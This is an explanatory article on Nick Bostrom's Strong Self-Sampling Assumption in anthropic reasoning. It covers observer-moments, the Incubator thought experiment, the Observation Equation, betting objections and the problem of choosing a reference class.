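# Bostrom's Strong Self-Sampling Assumption

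## What the assumption says and why Bostrom moved from observers to moments

The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA) is a rule in the philosophy of probability for reasoning about who and when you are. Under it, you treat your present moment of experience as if it were drawn at random from a class of such moments. Suppose you are on a ten-day ocean crossing in a windowless cabin. You are awake for the same number of hours each day, but you have lost count of the days, and nothing in your experience favours one day over another. Three tenths of the moments that might be your present one fall in the first three days, so you should be 30% confident that you are still in those days.

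The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA) is interesting because it can change what you ought to believe about things other than the date, such as how a coin fell or how many people will ever live. Nick Bostrom gave it its settled form in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), where it replaces a simpler rule about whole observers. Most of the case for the SSSA comes from what the simpler rule gets wrong or leaves out.

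### Selection effects and the rule about observers

If you catch a hundred fish in a pond and all are longer than six inches, but your net lets smaller fish through, you have learned nothing about whether the pond contains smaller fish. Bostrom, who credits the example to the physicist Arthur Eddington in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, uses it to introduce a bias that comes from the observer's own existence. Everyone who wonders how easily intelligent life evolves comes from a planet where it did evolve, whether such planets are common or extremely rare. Even polling every alien in the universe would not help if you did not know how many had answered, because all of them would report that intelligent life evolved on their planet. Bostrom calls such biases, which arise because someone must exist to have the data, "observation selection effects."

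Reasoning about them requires indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are. Ordinary descriptions of the world leave this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells the philosopher John Perry's example of an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. He can learn everything in both books and still not know that he is Lingens or that he is in that library.

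Cosmology gave Bostrom a practical reason to take such information seriously. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations will somewhere produce a brain having any experience a human can have. Every theory of a universe that large therefore implies that somebody measures the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, whatever its true temperature, so we cannot test the theory just by knowing that somebody gets this reading. We can test it using the fact that we got the reading ourselves, if we may regard ourselves as typical observers, because the theories disagree about what share of observers get it.

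Bostrom's first rule for using this information was the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers called your reference class. The randomness is a heuristic, and Bostrom does not suppose that any physical process assigned you your life at random. The rule produces only conditional credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

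The basic case for SSA is a thought experiment called Dungeon, from the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and every prisoner knows this. You are one of the prisoners. According to SSA, your credence that your cell is blue should be 0.9, which is also the answer most people give.

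Bostrom defends a credence of 0.9 with bets. If everyone bets on blue, 90% win, against about half if everyone flips a coin. The win rate alone is weak support, because other rules do as well or better. A rule that assigned each prisoner the right colour by name would win every bet, though no prisoner could know which such rule to pick. Certainty that one's cell is blue would also produce 90% winners, but it would mean accepting a bet on blue at any odds. A better argument considers the prisoners' combined winnings and losses. Suppose each prisoner pays *p* dollars for a ticket worth one dollar if the cell is blue. Together they pay 100*p* dollars and collect 90, so the group is sure to lose at any price above 90 cents. If they value the tickets below 90 cents, a bookmaker can buy the tickets from them at that lower price, and the group is again sure to lose. Assuming that all the prisoners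 should share one credence because they have the same evidence, only 0.9 protects them from a sure loss.

It makes no difference how the prisoners got to their cells; they might have been there since the beginning of the universe. They also don't need to live at the same time. In an example Bostrom borrows from the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a much later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one.

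### The Incubator

In both of those cases the number of observers is fixed. The difficulties start when that number depends on which hypothesis is true, and *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* isolates that feature in a case called Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it makes two rooms, with a black-bearded man in one and a white-bearded man in the other. On tails it makes one room, with a black-bearded man in it. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the setup. You find yourself in a room. The question is what your credence in tails should be, first in the dark and then after the lights come on and you see that your beard is black.

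| Way of reasoning | Credence in tails, in the dark | Credence in tails, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The naive reasoner sticks to the known chance of the coin throughout. Philosophers do generally accept that credence should match known chance, but only for someone with no other relevant information, and Bostrom argues that the beard is relevant information. A white beard would prove heads. If one possible result of looking in the mirror would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it. Before the lights come on, you think there is a one in four chance of finding a white beard (a half for heads, times a half for being the white-bearded man if so). Your initial credence of 1/2 in heads has to be the average of what you would believe after each discovery, weighted by its probability:

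1/2 = (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × *x*)

This makes *x*, your credence in heads given a black beard, equal to 1/3. Staying at 1/2 is incoherent.

SSA reaches the same number directly. On tails, every observer has a black beard. On heads, half of them do. So

P(tails | black) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

(The chapter's verbal account of this calculation swaps heads and tails; its formulas have them the right way round.)

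The last row of the table adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a rival principle that treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Its rationale is that a world with two observers has twice as many places for you to occupy. In the dark, heads therefore has probability 2/3 and tails 1/3. A black beard is twice as likely on tails as on heads, so seeing one lowers the probability of heads to 1/2.

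That cancellation is general, which makes SIA tempting to anyone who dislikes the Doomsday argument, which uses SSA to infer from our early place in human history that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought. Bostrom rejects SIA because of its consequences when nothing cancels it. If the incubator makes a million observers on heads instead of two, SIA implies that a man in the dark must be 99.9999% sure of heads before he has learned anything about his own case. Even if the coin is replaced with a wheel that gives heads only one time in a thousand, he should still put the odds at about a thousand to one in favour of heads.

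Bostrom's best-known version of the complaint is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates, equally good on physical grounds. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the more populous theory about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom thinks this is absurd and sees no relevant difference between the philosopher's reasoning and the use of SIA in Incubator. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* likewise calls SIA an ad hoc hypothesis and the arguments for it flawed or at best inconclusive. SIA still has defenders who are willing to side with the philosopher, and the thought experiment offers no argument against them except that the result is odd.

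But SSA without SIA also has strange consequences. In the Quantum Joe case, a man who knows he is alone in the universe so far builds a device with a one in ten chance of producing a zero. On any other result, a second machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Joe knows he is the first observer. Under SSA, the probability of being first is 1 if no clones follow, but only 1 in 10,001 if they do. His credence in a zero therefore rises from 0.1 to over 0.999, although he knows the physics of the device perfectly. Similar reasoning seems to let Adam and Eve rule out an unwanted pregnancy. Bostrom spends a chapter arguing that these cases don't commit SSA to paranormal causation or to contradicting the laws of chance. He still calls the results "deeply counterintuitive", and since he has ruled out SIA, he needs another way to avoid them.

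### From observers to moments

Bostrom had warned from the outset that SSA was provisional, comparing it to Wittgenstein's ladder, which one climbs and then kicks away. He replaces it in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, where he starts by noting that SSA covers ignorance about which observer you are but not about what time it is. You can know exactly who you are and still not know the time, which can be just as relevant as evidence.

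The chapter's example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, after which he dies. He cannot remember anything for long, but posters in both rooms describe the whole arrangement. SSA does not determine how confident he should be at any point that he is in Room 1, because there is only one observer he could be.

To handle such cases, Bostrom divides each observer into brief time-segments called observer-moments. The SSSA applies SSA to these segments, so each observer-moment should reason as if it were randomly drawn from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Two thirds of Mr. Amnesiac's moments occur in Room 1, so each should have a credence of 2/3 that it is in Room 1 and 1/3 that it is in Room 2.

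The SSSA still gives a probability of 2/3 for being in Room 1 if two different people occupy the rooms, one living for two hours in Room 1 and the other for one hour in Room 2, with the lights out and no memory of how long they have been there. SSA also applies in this case, and it yields 1/2 if each person gets equal weight. Bostrom supports 2/3 by imagining that the observers must bet on their location every five minutes. They make 24 bets in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2, so the odds at which they jointly break even correspond to 2/3. This support is weaker than it was in Dungeon because the result depends heavily on the betting schedule. If each person bet only once in a lifetime, the break-even figure would be 1/2. Someone who already thinks that moments are the right things to count will find the five-minute schedule natural.

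Bostrom leaves open how long a moment is, and for most purposes he can. Mr. Amnesiac has 24 five-minute moments in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2, or 7,200 and 3,600 if each moment lasts one second, so the ratio is two to one either way. The moments must be equal in length and short enough for the problem at hand. If his time in Room 1 were divided into hours and his time in Room 2 into minutes, he would have 2 moments in Room 1 and 60 in Room 2, and the unequal division alone would lower his credence in being in Room 1 to 1/31.

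*Observation Selection Theory* suggests that observer-moments should be equal in subjective time, by which Bostrom means the amount of thinking and experience that takes place, not how long an interval feels. If two similar minds run on two computers, the computer with the faster clock rate produces more experience per second, and so plausibly more observer-moments. If it runs twice as fast and both run for an hour, a mind that cannot tell which computer it is on should have a credence of 2/3 that it is on the faster one. Bostrom bases nothing else on this suggestion. In a footnote, he also asks whether clearer or more intense moments should carry extra weight, and whether individual thoughts might be the more basic unit, but he answers neither question.

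The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, gives another reason to count moments. Future observers may live far longer than we do and process information at very different rates. If people became immortal and stopped having children, the Doomsday argument's prediction that few more humans will be born could come true without anyone dying. Counting observers would not distinguish that future from extinction.

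The SSSA is stronger than SSA because it uses more information, but Bostrom argues that this sometimes leaves a reasoner with more freedom. When the lights come on in Incubator, the man learns that his beard is black, and he is also no longer at a moment when he doesn't know its color. SSA takes account of only the first change. The case against the naive answer assumed that nothing else relevant had changed, which is open to question once time counts as evidence. Bostrom's way of avoiding SSA's unwelcome results depends on this second change, because it lets different moments of one person's life have different reference classes.

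### Two versions of the wording

The SSSA first appears in Bostrom's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), without the reference class that later versions mention. Each observer at each moment reasons as if that moment were a random draw from all observer-moments. The principle's purpose there was also narrower. Counting moments was a way to weight observers by how long they live and how much of that time they spend awake. Bostrom let the reference class vary from one moment to another only in the final chapter, where he called the resulting principle SSSA-R. The original SSSA is the special case in which all observer-moments belong to one class.

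The 2002 book drops the separate name and builds the reference class into the SSSA itself. The thesis's SSSA thus became one option among several under the book's SSSA, and Bostrom had come to regard that option as the source of the trouble. The two versions are easy to confuse. Ćirković, for example, quotes the thesis wording, with its single class of all observer-moments, but cites it as Bostrom 2002.

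## How to calculate with observer-moments

You can apply the SSSA to a problem in five steps.

1. List the possible worlds and give each one a prior credence. This is how likely you think that world is before you take account of who or when you are.
2. List the observer-moments in each world.
3. Mark every moment that has the same evidence as your present one.
4. Decide which moments belong to the reference class of each marked moment.
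5. Divide each world's prior equally among the class members in that world. Then add up the shares of the marked moments. Your credence in a hypothesis is the fraction of this total that belongs to marked moments for which the hypothesis is true.

The first three steps only describe the problem. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

### The Observation Equation

Bostrom condenses this procedure into a formula he calls the Observation Equation (OE):

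P(h | e) = (1/γ) Σ P(w_σ) / |O_σ ∩ O(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in both O_h and O_e

γ = Σ P(w_σ) / |O_σ ∩ O(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in O_e

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | The hypothesis |
| e | Your evidence |
| σ | An observer-moment; the sums take these one at a time |
| w_σ | The possible world that contains σ |
| P(w_σ) | Your prior credence in that world |
| O_h, O_e | The possible observer-moments for which h is true, and those for which e is true |
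| O_σ | The reference class of σ |
| O(w_σ) | All the observer-moments in σ's world |
| γ | A constant that makes your credences add up to 1 |

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and the vertical bars mean the number of members. The denominator is therefore the number of members of σ's reference class in σ's own world. The overlap is needed because O_σ also includes moments in other possible worlds. A hypothesis about the world, such as "the coin fell heads", is true for every moment in a heads world, while a hypothesis about yourself, such as "I have a black beard", is true only for the moments of people with black beards.

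The blog post *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016) points out that this is essentially the usual formula for conditional probability. The numerator is the probability that the hypothesis is true and you have your evidence, and the denominator is the total probability that you have your evidence. Its distinctive step is to divide each world's prior among that world's observers. Adding observers to a world makes each share smaller but doesn't change the world's prior, so the formula avoids the Self-Indication Assumption.

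### Incubator, with the lights off and on

*Observation Selection Theory* illustrates the formula with a third version of Incubator. As before, heads produces a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man, while tails produces only a black-bearded man. Each man now spends one hour in the dark and then one hour with the lights on and a mirror. If each hour counts as one observer-moment, there are four observer-moments on heads and two on tails.

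The table gives each moment's share under two choices of reference class. The first is the universal reference class, which contains all the moments. The second divides them into three classes: moments when the observer doesn't know their beard colour, moments when they see a black beard, and moments when they see a white one.

| Observer-moment | Share with one universal class | Share with three classes |
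|---|---|---|
| Heads, black-bearded man, dark | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Heads, white-bearded man, dark | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Heads, black-bearded man, lit | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Heads, white-bearded man, lit | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Tails, black-bearded man, dark | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Tails, black-bearded man, lit | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose you see a black beard. Two moments have the same evidence as you, one on heads and one on tails. With the universal class, their shares are 1/8 and 1/4. Their sum, γ, is 3/8, so your credence in heads is (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. A quarter of all moments on heads include seeing a black beard, compared with half on tails, so this evidence is twice as likely on tails.

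With three classes, a moment that sees a black beard is the only member of its class in its world, so it gets the world's whole prior. The two shares are 1/2 each, so γ is 1 and your credence in heads is 1/2.

The other two situations come out the same under both choices. In the dark, your credence in heads is 1/2. If you see a white beard you should be certain of heads, because no such moment exists on tails. (*Observation Selection Theory* misprints this case twice. Its formulas have "black" where they should have "white", and a later remark has the white beard implying tails.)

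In practice you would also know irrelevant things, such as whether your toe hurts. Suppose a painful toe is equally likely on heads and tails. You can then split each world into one where the black-bearded man's toe hurts in the second hour and one where it doesn't, with a prior of 1/4 for each of the four worlds. If you see a black beard and your toe hurts, the answers are still 1/3 and 1/2.

Bostrom's thesis also applies the formula to a case with no dark period, which is closer to the Doomsday argument. One observer exists from the start, and on heads a second joins an hour later. The experiment ends after two hours, and a clock on the wall shows the time. Counting one moment per observer per hour, heads has three moments and tails has two. If all moments share one reference class, the first-hour observer gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so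 the credence in heads is 2/5. Being early is then evidence for the outcome with fewer later moments. If early and late moments have separate reference classes, the credence in heads stays at 1/2.

### Why the answer may stay at one half

With three classes, a black-bearded man's credence in heads is 1/2 in the dark and 1/2 after the lights come on. Bostrom had earlier rejected the naive reasoner's identical credences as incoherent, because your credence before looking should equal the weighted average of the credences you might have afterwards. Here that average, for tails, is (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8.

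The same conflict appears if you ask, while in the dark, how likely tails is given that your beard is black. The answer is still 2/3 under either choice of reference class, and by the earlier argument, you should adopt that probability once you see that your beard is black.

*Observation Selection Theory* rejects that last step. By the second hour, you have learned your beard colour, but you have lost the information that your present moment is an early one, because that is no longer true. The sentence "this observer-moment has a black beard" also means something different, since "this" now refers to a different moment. Your new evidence is therefore not your old evidence plus a fact about your beard. If your reference class in the second hour contains no dark moments, learning that you are in the second hour gives you no evidence about the coin.

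Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, gives a general condition for applying an earlier conditional credence later. Suppose you had some credence in X given E, and you then learn E. You should adopt that credence in X only if the conditional credence is the same at the later moment as it was at the earlier one. Bostrom thinks this holds in ordinary life, where the change of moment has no bearing on X. Incubator would be an exception if the two hours have different reference classes.

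In this defence, Bostrom claims only that separate classes are permitted, not that they are required. That is enough to make the earlier argument for 2/3 inconclusive. He prefers separate classes because a universal class leads to results such as Quantum Joe's confidence about his device. Someone who can accept those results can keep the universal class.

He adds that the three classes are not arbitrary, since they separate moments with different information about the coin. Even so, most of the motivation for them comes from the answers they produce. *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (2008) similarly calls the method "somewhat ad-hoc" because Bostrom developed it from examples and attempts to solve paradoxes.

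Katja Grace's *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* attacks the defence more directly. It criticises Bostrom's treatment of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who may wake twice, with a drug erasing her memory of the first waking, but the argument carries over to Incubator. In the second hour, you know what evidence you had in the first. You know that you then gave tails a probability of 2/3 on the assumption that you would later see a black beard, and you have now seen one. You had the same priors then and were judging the same coin toss, so it is hard to see why you should now give tails a different probability.

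Grace appeals to Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that rational people with the same priors cannot knowingly disagree. The theorem does not directly cover beliefs about one's own location. Grace acknowledges this complication but thinks we can restate the two credences as answers to the same question. This looks easy in Incubator, because "the man in this room has a black beard" is about the same man in both hours, even though "this observer-moment" refers to a different moment in each. The change of reference therefore doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, and the explanation has to come from the choice of reference class.

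### The betting objection

The mismatch between your credences in the two hours can also cost you money. Suppose a bookmaker in the dark room, who knows no more than you do, offers you a ticket for $16. It pays $24 if the coin landed tails, and you get your $16 back if your beard is white. Your credence in tails given a black beard is 2/3, so the price is fair.

If the lights come on and your beard is black, your credence in tails is now 1/2. The ticket is worth $12 to you, and you sell it back at that price. You have lost $4, a sixth of the ticket's face value, whichever way the coin landed. If your beard is white, you break even.

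A side bet makes the loss certain. While you are still in the dark, the bookmaker also sells you a ticket that pays $4 if your beard is black. You think this has a probability of 3/4, so you pay $3.

| Transaction | Black beard | White beard |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the tails ticket | −$16 | −$16 |
| Sell it back, or get a refund | +$12 | +$16 |
| Buy the beard ticket | −$3 | −$3 |
| Collect on the beard ticket | +$4 | $0 |
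| Total | −$3 | −$3 |

The $3 is an eighth of $24, which matches the gap between 5/8 and 1/2. With the universal class you would avoid this loss, because you would value the first ticket at $16 in both hours if your beard were black.

One reply is that you could foresee the loss, so you should not pay $16 for the ticket if you know you will sell it for $12. This protects you from the bookmaker, but you would still disagree with your later self about whether to sell. Suppose someone gives you an ordinary $24 ticket on tails while you are in the dark. Its expected value is $12 if you keep it, but only $9 if you will sell it for $12 on seeing a black beard. You would therefore pay up to $3 to have the ticket locked away so that you can't sell it.

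Bostrom considers a similar set of bets in his paper on Sleeping Beauty. He replies that Beauty can reasonably refuse bets that match her credences, because she forgets the first occasion and so may make the losing bet twice. Grace objects that Beauty's second bet is void and so can't change what the first is worth. Either way, the reply doesn't help in Incubator, where nobody forgets anything important and each man receives each offer once. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, similarly ties the gap between odds and credences to agents who might experience more than one of the positions they are unsure about, but the man in the dark will never be both the black-bearded man and the white-bearded one.

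The number of men still depends on the coin, and this matters if you care about everyone's money. The tails ticket is void for a white-bearded man, so exactly one man has a valid ticket whichever way the coin lands, and it loses on heads and wins on tails. If you care equally about all the men's winnings, a fair price in the dark is therefore $12, the same as after the lights come on, and the loss disappears. But if you care only about yourself, you should still value the ticket at $16. Bostrom also can't treat pooled winnings as a general guide to credence, since he notes that they would support the Presumptuous Philosopher.

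A better reply is that a sure loss doesn't always show irrationality. Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a game in which you and another player each have a box. Both boxes contain $60 if a coin fell heads and nothing if it fell tails. You keep any money you find, but you pay $40 if you open an empty box and another $40 if the other player opens one. Opening your box raises your expected payoff by $10, whatever the other player does. But if you both open your boxes, you each expect to lose $10, and a further bet that seems worth taking turns this into a certain loss of $5. Schwarz concludes that neither player is irrational, because neither controls what the other does.

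Incubator differs slightly, since in the dark you can foresee the later sale and refuse to buy. Still, a bookmaker can profit from any two people with different credences, and this doesn't show that either is inconsistent. If we assess each observer-moment as a separate reasoner, the bets likewise show only that two moments disagree.

The defender can treat the earlier and later man much as we would treat two strangers. But all learning involves moving from one moment to another. A chemist who has read a thermometer is at a later moment than when she was about to read it. As Grace points out, if a change of moment were enough to excuse a sure loss, little would be left of the requirement to update consistently. So the defender needs to explain when a change of moment matters, and in particular why it matters for a bet on a coin that has already landed. Changes in self-locating information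 also don't obviously force us to give up the usual rules. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that standard Bayesian methods can represent even the Sleeping Beauty problem.

The betting objection shows that if you use separate classes, you have to accept that you can disagree with your earlier self about an ordinary coin, even though you remember your earlier reasoning and find no mistake in it. This doesn't refute the use of separate classes, and someone who finds Quantum Joe's conclusion even harder to believe might reasonably accept the disagreement.

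### Weights and infinite worlds

The Observation Equation gives equal shares to all the class members in a world, but Bostrom also allows for a weighted version, which multiplies each moment's term in the sums by a number μ(σ) and changes γ to match. Mr. Amnesiac, for example, spends twice as long in Room 1 as in Room 2. If his experiences in Room 2 are clearer and each moment there has twice the weight, the two rooms have equal total weight, and his credence that he is in Room 1 falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

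When you compare different worlds, if you apply the weights only in the numerator, a world where every experience is twice as vivid becomes twice as probable for that reason alone. To avoid this, you would also have to replace the count in the denominator with the sum of the weights.

Bostrom uses weights mainly for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which says that reality constantly branches, with different outcomes in different branches. In some versions, the chance of finding yourself at a given moment depends on that moment's quantum measure, which can serve as the weight. Bostrom takes no position on whether this interpretation is correct, but if it is, the weighted formula could apply very widely. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that in a branching universe almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are about our own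 location.

Even the unweighted formula is difficult to apply to cosmology, because you need to know how many observers each theory implies and what they observe. *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis* (2012) does not apply it directly to specific multiverse theories, on the grounds that they are not detailed enough to supply this information.

Infinite worlds are a more basic problem. If a world contains infinitely many members of your reference class, dividing its prior equally among them gives each one zero. Counting them doesn't give you a fraction either. Suppose Dungeon had an endless row of cells, in which nine blue cells were always followed by a red one. It seems your credence in being in a blue cell should still be 0.9. But there are infinitely many cells of each colour, so you could also list them all by alternating blue and red, which would suggest 1/2.

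One solution is to count the cells in longer and longer stretches of the actual row, where the proportion of blue cells approaches 0.9. Similarly, Bostrom says in a footnote that the infinite case seems to require spatial densities of observer-moments, but he leaves the details outside the scope of the book. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) avoids the problem by assuming a finite number of observers, although it opens by saying that the most favoured cosmological theories imply an infinite world.

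## How to choose a reference class

A reference class can be too narrow or too wide. The narrowest is the minimal reference class (ℜ0), which contains only the observer-moments you cannot tell apart from your own. If you have a pain in your toe, an observer-moment with a pain in the finger is outside your minimal class, because you know it isn't yours. The class does include the observer-moments of people whose brains are in exactly the same state as yours, or differ only in ways neither of you could notice. The widest is the universal reference class (ℜU), which contains every observer-moment. Bostrom rejects both, but his argument against the minimal class is much stronger than his argument against the universal one.

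### Why the minimal class is too narrow

*Observation Selection Theory* grants that ℜ0 is neat, clear-cut and non-arbitrary, and that it avoids results like Quantum Joe's. But every member of ℜ0 shares your evidence, so that evidence cannot favour one theory over another if both imply that someone has it.

This follows from how the Observation Equation divides a world's prior. Suppose *n* moments in some world have your evidence. Under ℜ0 those moments make up the whole reference class, so each gets 1/*n* of the prior. All of them count towards your credence in that world, so their shares add up to the full prior, whatever *n* is. Worlds where no moment has your evidence get zero credence, and the rest keep their prior odds relative to one another.

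Bostrom illustrates the problem with a case called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. Two theories, T1 and T2, are equally likely at the start, and on each there are three people in three rooms. On T1, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On T2, one has a black beard and two have white ones. You can see that your beard is black, but you can't see into the other rooms.

With the minimal class, the two black-bearded people on T1 each get a probability of 1/4, for a total of 1/2. The one on T2 also gets 1/2, so your credence in T1 stays at 1/2. If everyone is in one broad class, each person gets 1/6. The black-bearded people then total 1/3 on T1 and 1/6 on T2, so your credence in T1 rises to 2/3.

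The obvious argument for 2/3 is that, before you looked in a mirror, you would have thought a black beard twice as likely on T1. But Bostrom refused to rely on that kind of argument in Incubator, and a defender of ℜ0 can do the same here. The case against ℜ0 therefore rests mainly on cosmology, where the consequences of ℜ0 are harder to accept.

In a large universe, chance fluctuations would produce brains that Bostrom calls "freak observers", and most of what they observe is misleading. Suppose the background radiation is at 2.7 kelvin according to theory T1 and 3.1 kelvin according to theory T2. The theories start out equally likely, each implies 1,000 observer-moments, and you read a temperature of 2.7 kelvin.

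| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moments that read 2.7 K | 990 | 10 |
| Moments that read 3.1 K | 10 | 990 |
| Total share of the 2.7 K moments, minimal class | 990 × 1/1,980 = 1/2 | 10 × 1/20 = 1/2 |
| Total share of the 2.7 K moments, one broad class | 990 × 1/2,000 = 0.495 | 10 × 1/2,000 = 0.005 |

Your credence in T1 is 1/2 with the minimal class and 0.99 with the broad one. If the freak observers were even rarer, the second credence would be closer to 1, but the first would still be 1/2 as long as T2 implied that at least one freak observer existed.

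In his paper on big worlds, Bostrom points out that if the reading were irrelevant, further astronomy would be a waste of money once we knew the universe was infinite. The same would apply to every other science. Assuming that our observations are accurate doesn't help, because fluctuations can also produce a brain together with a working thermometer and a small region that really is at 2.7 kelvin. An observer there would be right about the local temperature, but that temperature would be poor evidence about the universe as a whole.

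Bostrom's chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied* argues that a class only slightly wider than ℜ0 fixes this, because regular observers' readings cluster around the true value while freak observers' readings are close to random. Suppose you read 2.70, and you widen the class to include people who are just like you except that they read 2.68, 2.69, 2.71 or 2.72. On T1, say 80% of this class reads 2.70. On T2, the class consists of freak observers spread evenly over the five readings, so only 20% reads 2.70. Your reading therefore raises your credence in T1 from 1/2 to 0.8.

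Freak observers are random in other respects too. If ten independent features of your experience each favoured T1 by the same four to one, the combined odds would be about a million to one. But the reference class must be wider than the ordinary scatter in good readings, because within that scatter the readings are spread about as evenly under T1 as under T2.

### The weaker case against the universal class

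Bostrom has no comparable proof against ℜU, only unwelcome results such as Quantum Joe's. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* accordingly calls this bound "less firm".

Some physicists do keep the universal class, ℜU. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, endorses the SSSA with this class, on the principle that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations should add up to 1. Suppose a theory says that one region contains an observer who sees D1, and 999 regions each contain an observer who sees D2. Both observations certainly occur, so the probabilities that they occur add up to 2. The probability that *you* see D1 is 0.001 and the probability that you see D2 is 0.999, which add up to 1, and Page uses these to test theories. If he used the probabilities that the observations occur at all, the theory that everything possible exists would fit any data perfectly.

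This is a good argument against ℜ0, but it is less decisive against classes between the two extremes. With three classes in Incubator, each of the three situations on heads has probability 1 for the people in it, so the total is 3, which breaks Page's rule. But the probabilities for each observer-moment add up to 1, because situations outside its class get zero. The rule therefore excludes the three classes only if a theory must give every observer the same probabilities, and anyone who lets the class vary between moments denies that.

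The choice can also affect predictions about the future. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, takes all conscious observers across space and time as the class. Animals vastly outnumber humans, which makes human observer-moments look atypical, so Pereira weights each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it. But a conscious superintelligence would have a far larger mind than ours, and if such minds came to dominate, we would be atypical again. Pereira concludes that we will probably not create them.

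Suppose you give a 50% chance to a future in which such AIs have 99.9% of all weighted experience, and a 50% chance to one in which minds like ours have nearly all of it. With Pereira's reference class, the fact that you are human lowers the probability of the AI future from 50% to about 0.1%. If your class contains only human moments, that probability stays at 50%. Neither calculation uses any fact about how AI works. The weights are also open to question, since Pereira introduces them to make humans typical and admits that we don't know whether human consciousness outweighs that of other animals.

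### Which differences are relevant

Between the two bounds, Bostrom asks only that the class not be arbitrary. An irrelevant difference between two observer-moments is no reason to put them in separate classes. But he doesn't define "relevant", and he allows that an exact definition may be impossible.

Bostrom's examples leave it unclear whether observers with different information belong in different reference classes. In Incubator, he puts the black-bearded man and the white-bearded man in different classes because they have different information about the coin. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, people with different beards also have different information about which theory is true, but he needs them in the same class.

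One difference between the cases is that the white-bearded man in Incubator can deduce how the coin fell, while everyone in the other case has to guess. *Observation Selection Theory* considers a principle along these lines, that you should follow the rule you expect to give the right answer to the largest fraction of the observer-moments applying it. Someone who already knows the answer is arguably not applying the rule. Bostrom doesn't adopt the principle, partly because it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule. Working out the expected fraction also requires credences, which depend on the rule you are trying to choose.

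*Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (Friederich 2017) offers a more definite criterion, which is that your reference class should include exactly those observers you could be, given your background information and the theory you are testing. Friederich takes an example from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, in which one theory implies that Jupiter has many more intelligent inhabitants than Earth. If those Jovians are in your class, being human counts heavily against the theory, even without any observations of Jupiter. But if your background information includes the fact that you are human, you couldn't be a Jovian, so the Jovians are left out of your class and being human no longer counts against the theory.

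This criterion shifts much of the difficulty to the choice of background information. If everything you know counts as background, the criterion gives you ℜ0 again. To test T1 against T2, you have to exclude your temperature reading from the background, and you still need a reason for excluding that fact and not others.

Srednicki and Hartle hoped to choose a reference class empirically, by testing candidate classes alongside physical theories. Friederich replies that there is no true reference class to discover, unlike a coin's bias, which repeated tosses can reveal.

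### Subjectivity and the robustness test

Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always remain somewhat subjective. He compares it to the choice of ordinary priors, where many philosophers accept that reasonable people can differ within limits. On this view, your reference class reflects the part of your prior that concerns who and when you are.

*Observation Selection Theory Applied* uses the comparison to explain why some anthropic arguments are more scientific than others. Someone with strange enough priors could look at all our data and still doubt that the moon is smaller than the Earth. We treat the moon's smaller size as established because no reasonable person has such priors. Similarly, Bostrom proposes that an anthropic argument is more scientific the less its conclusion depends on which reasonable reference class you choose. He ranks the applications roughly as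 follows.

| Application | What it requires of the class | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| We are very unlikely to be freak observers | Slightly wider than ℜ0 | Extremely rigorous |
| The order we see around us is not a chance fluctuation in a disordered universe | Includes moments like ours that see a smaller orderly region | Very solid |
| Drivers often find themselves in the slow lane because more drivers are there | Doesn't favour moments in fast lanes | Very firm |
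| We can estimate how many improbable steps human evolution needed | Doesn't favour observers whose species took as long as ours to evolve | Somewhat weaker |
| The Doomsday argument | Includes people in the distant future, even if their minds are very different | Not rigorous |

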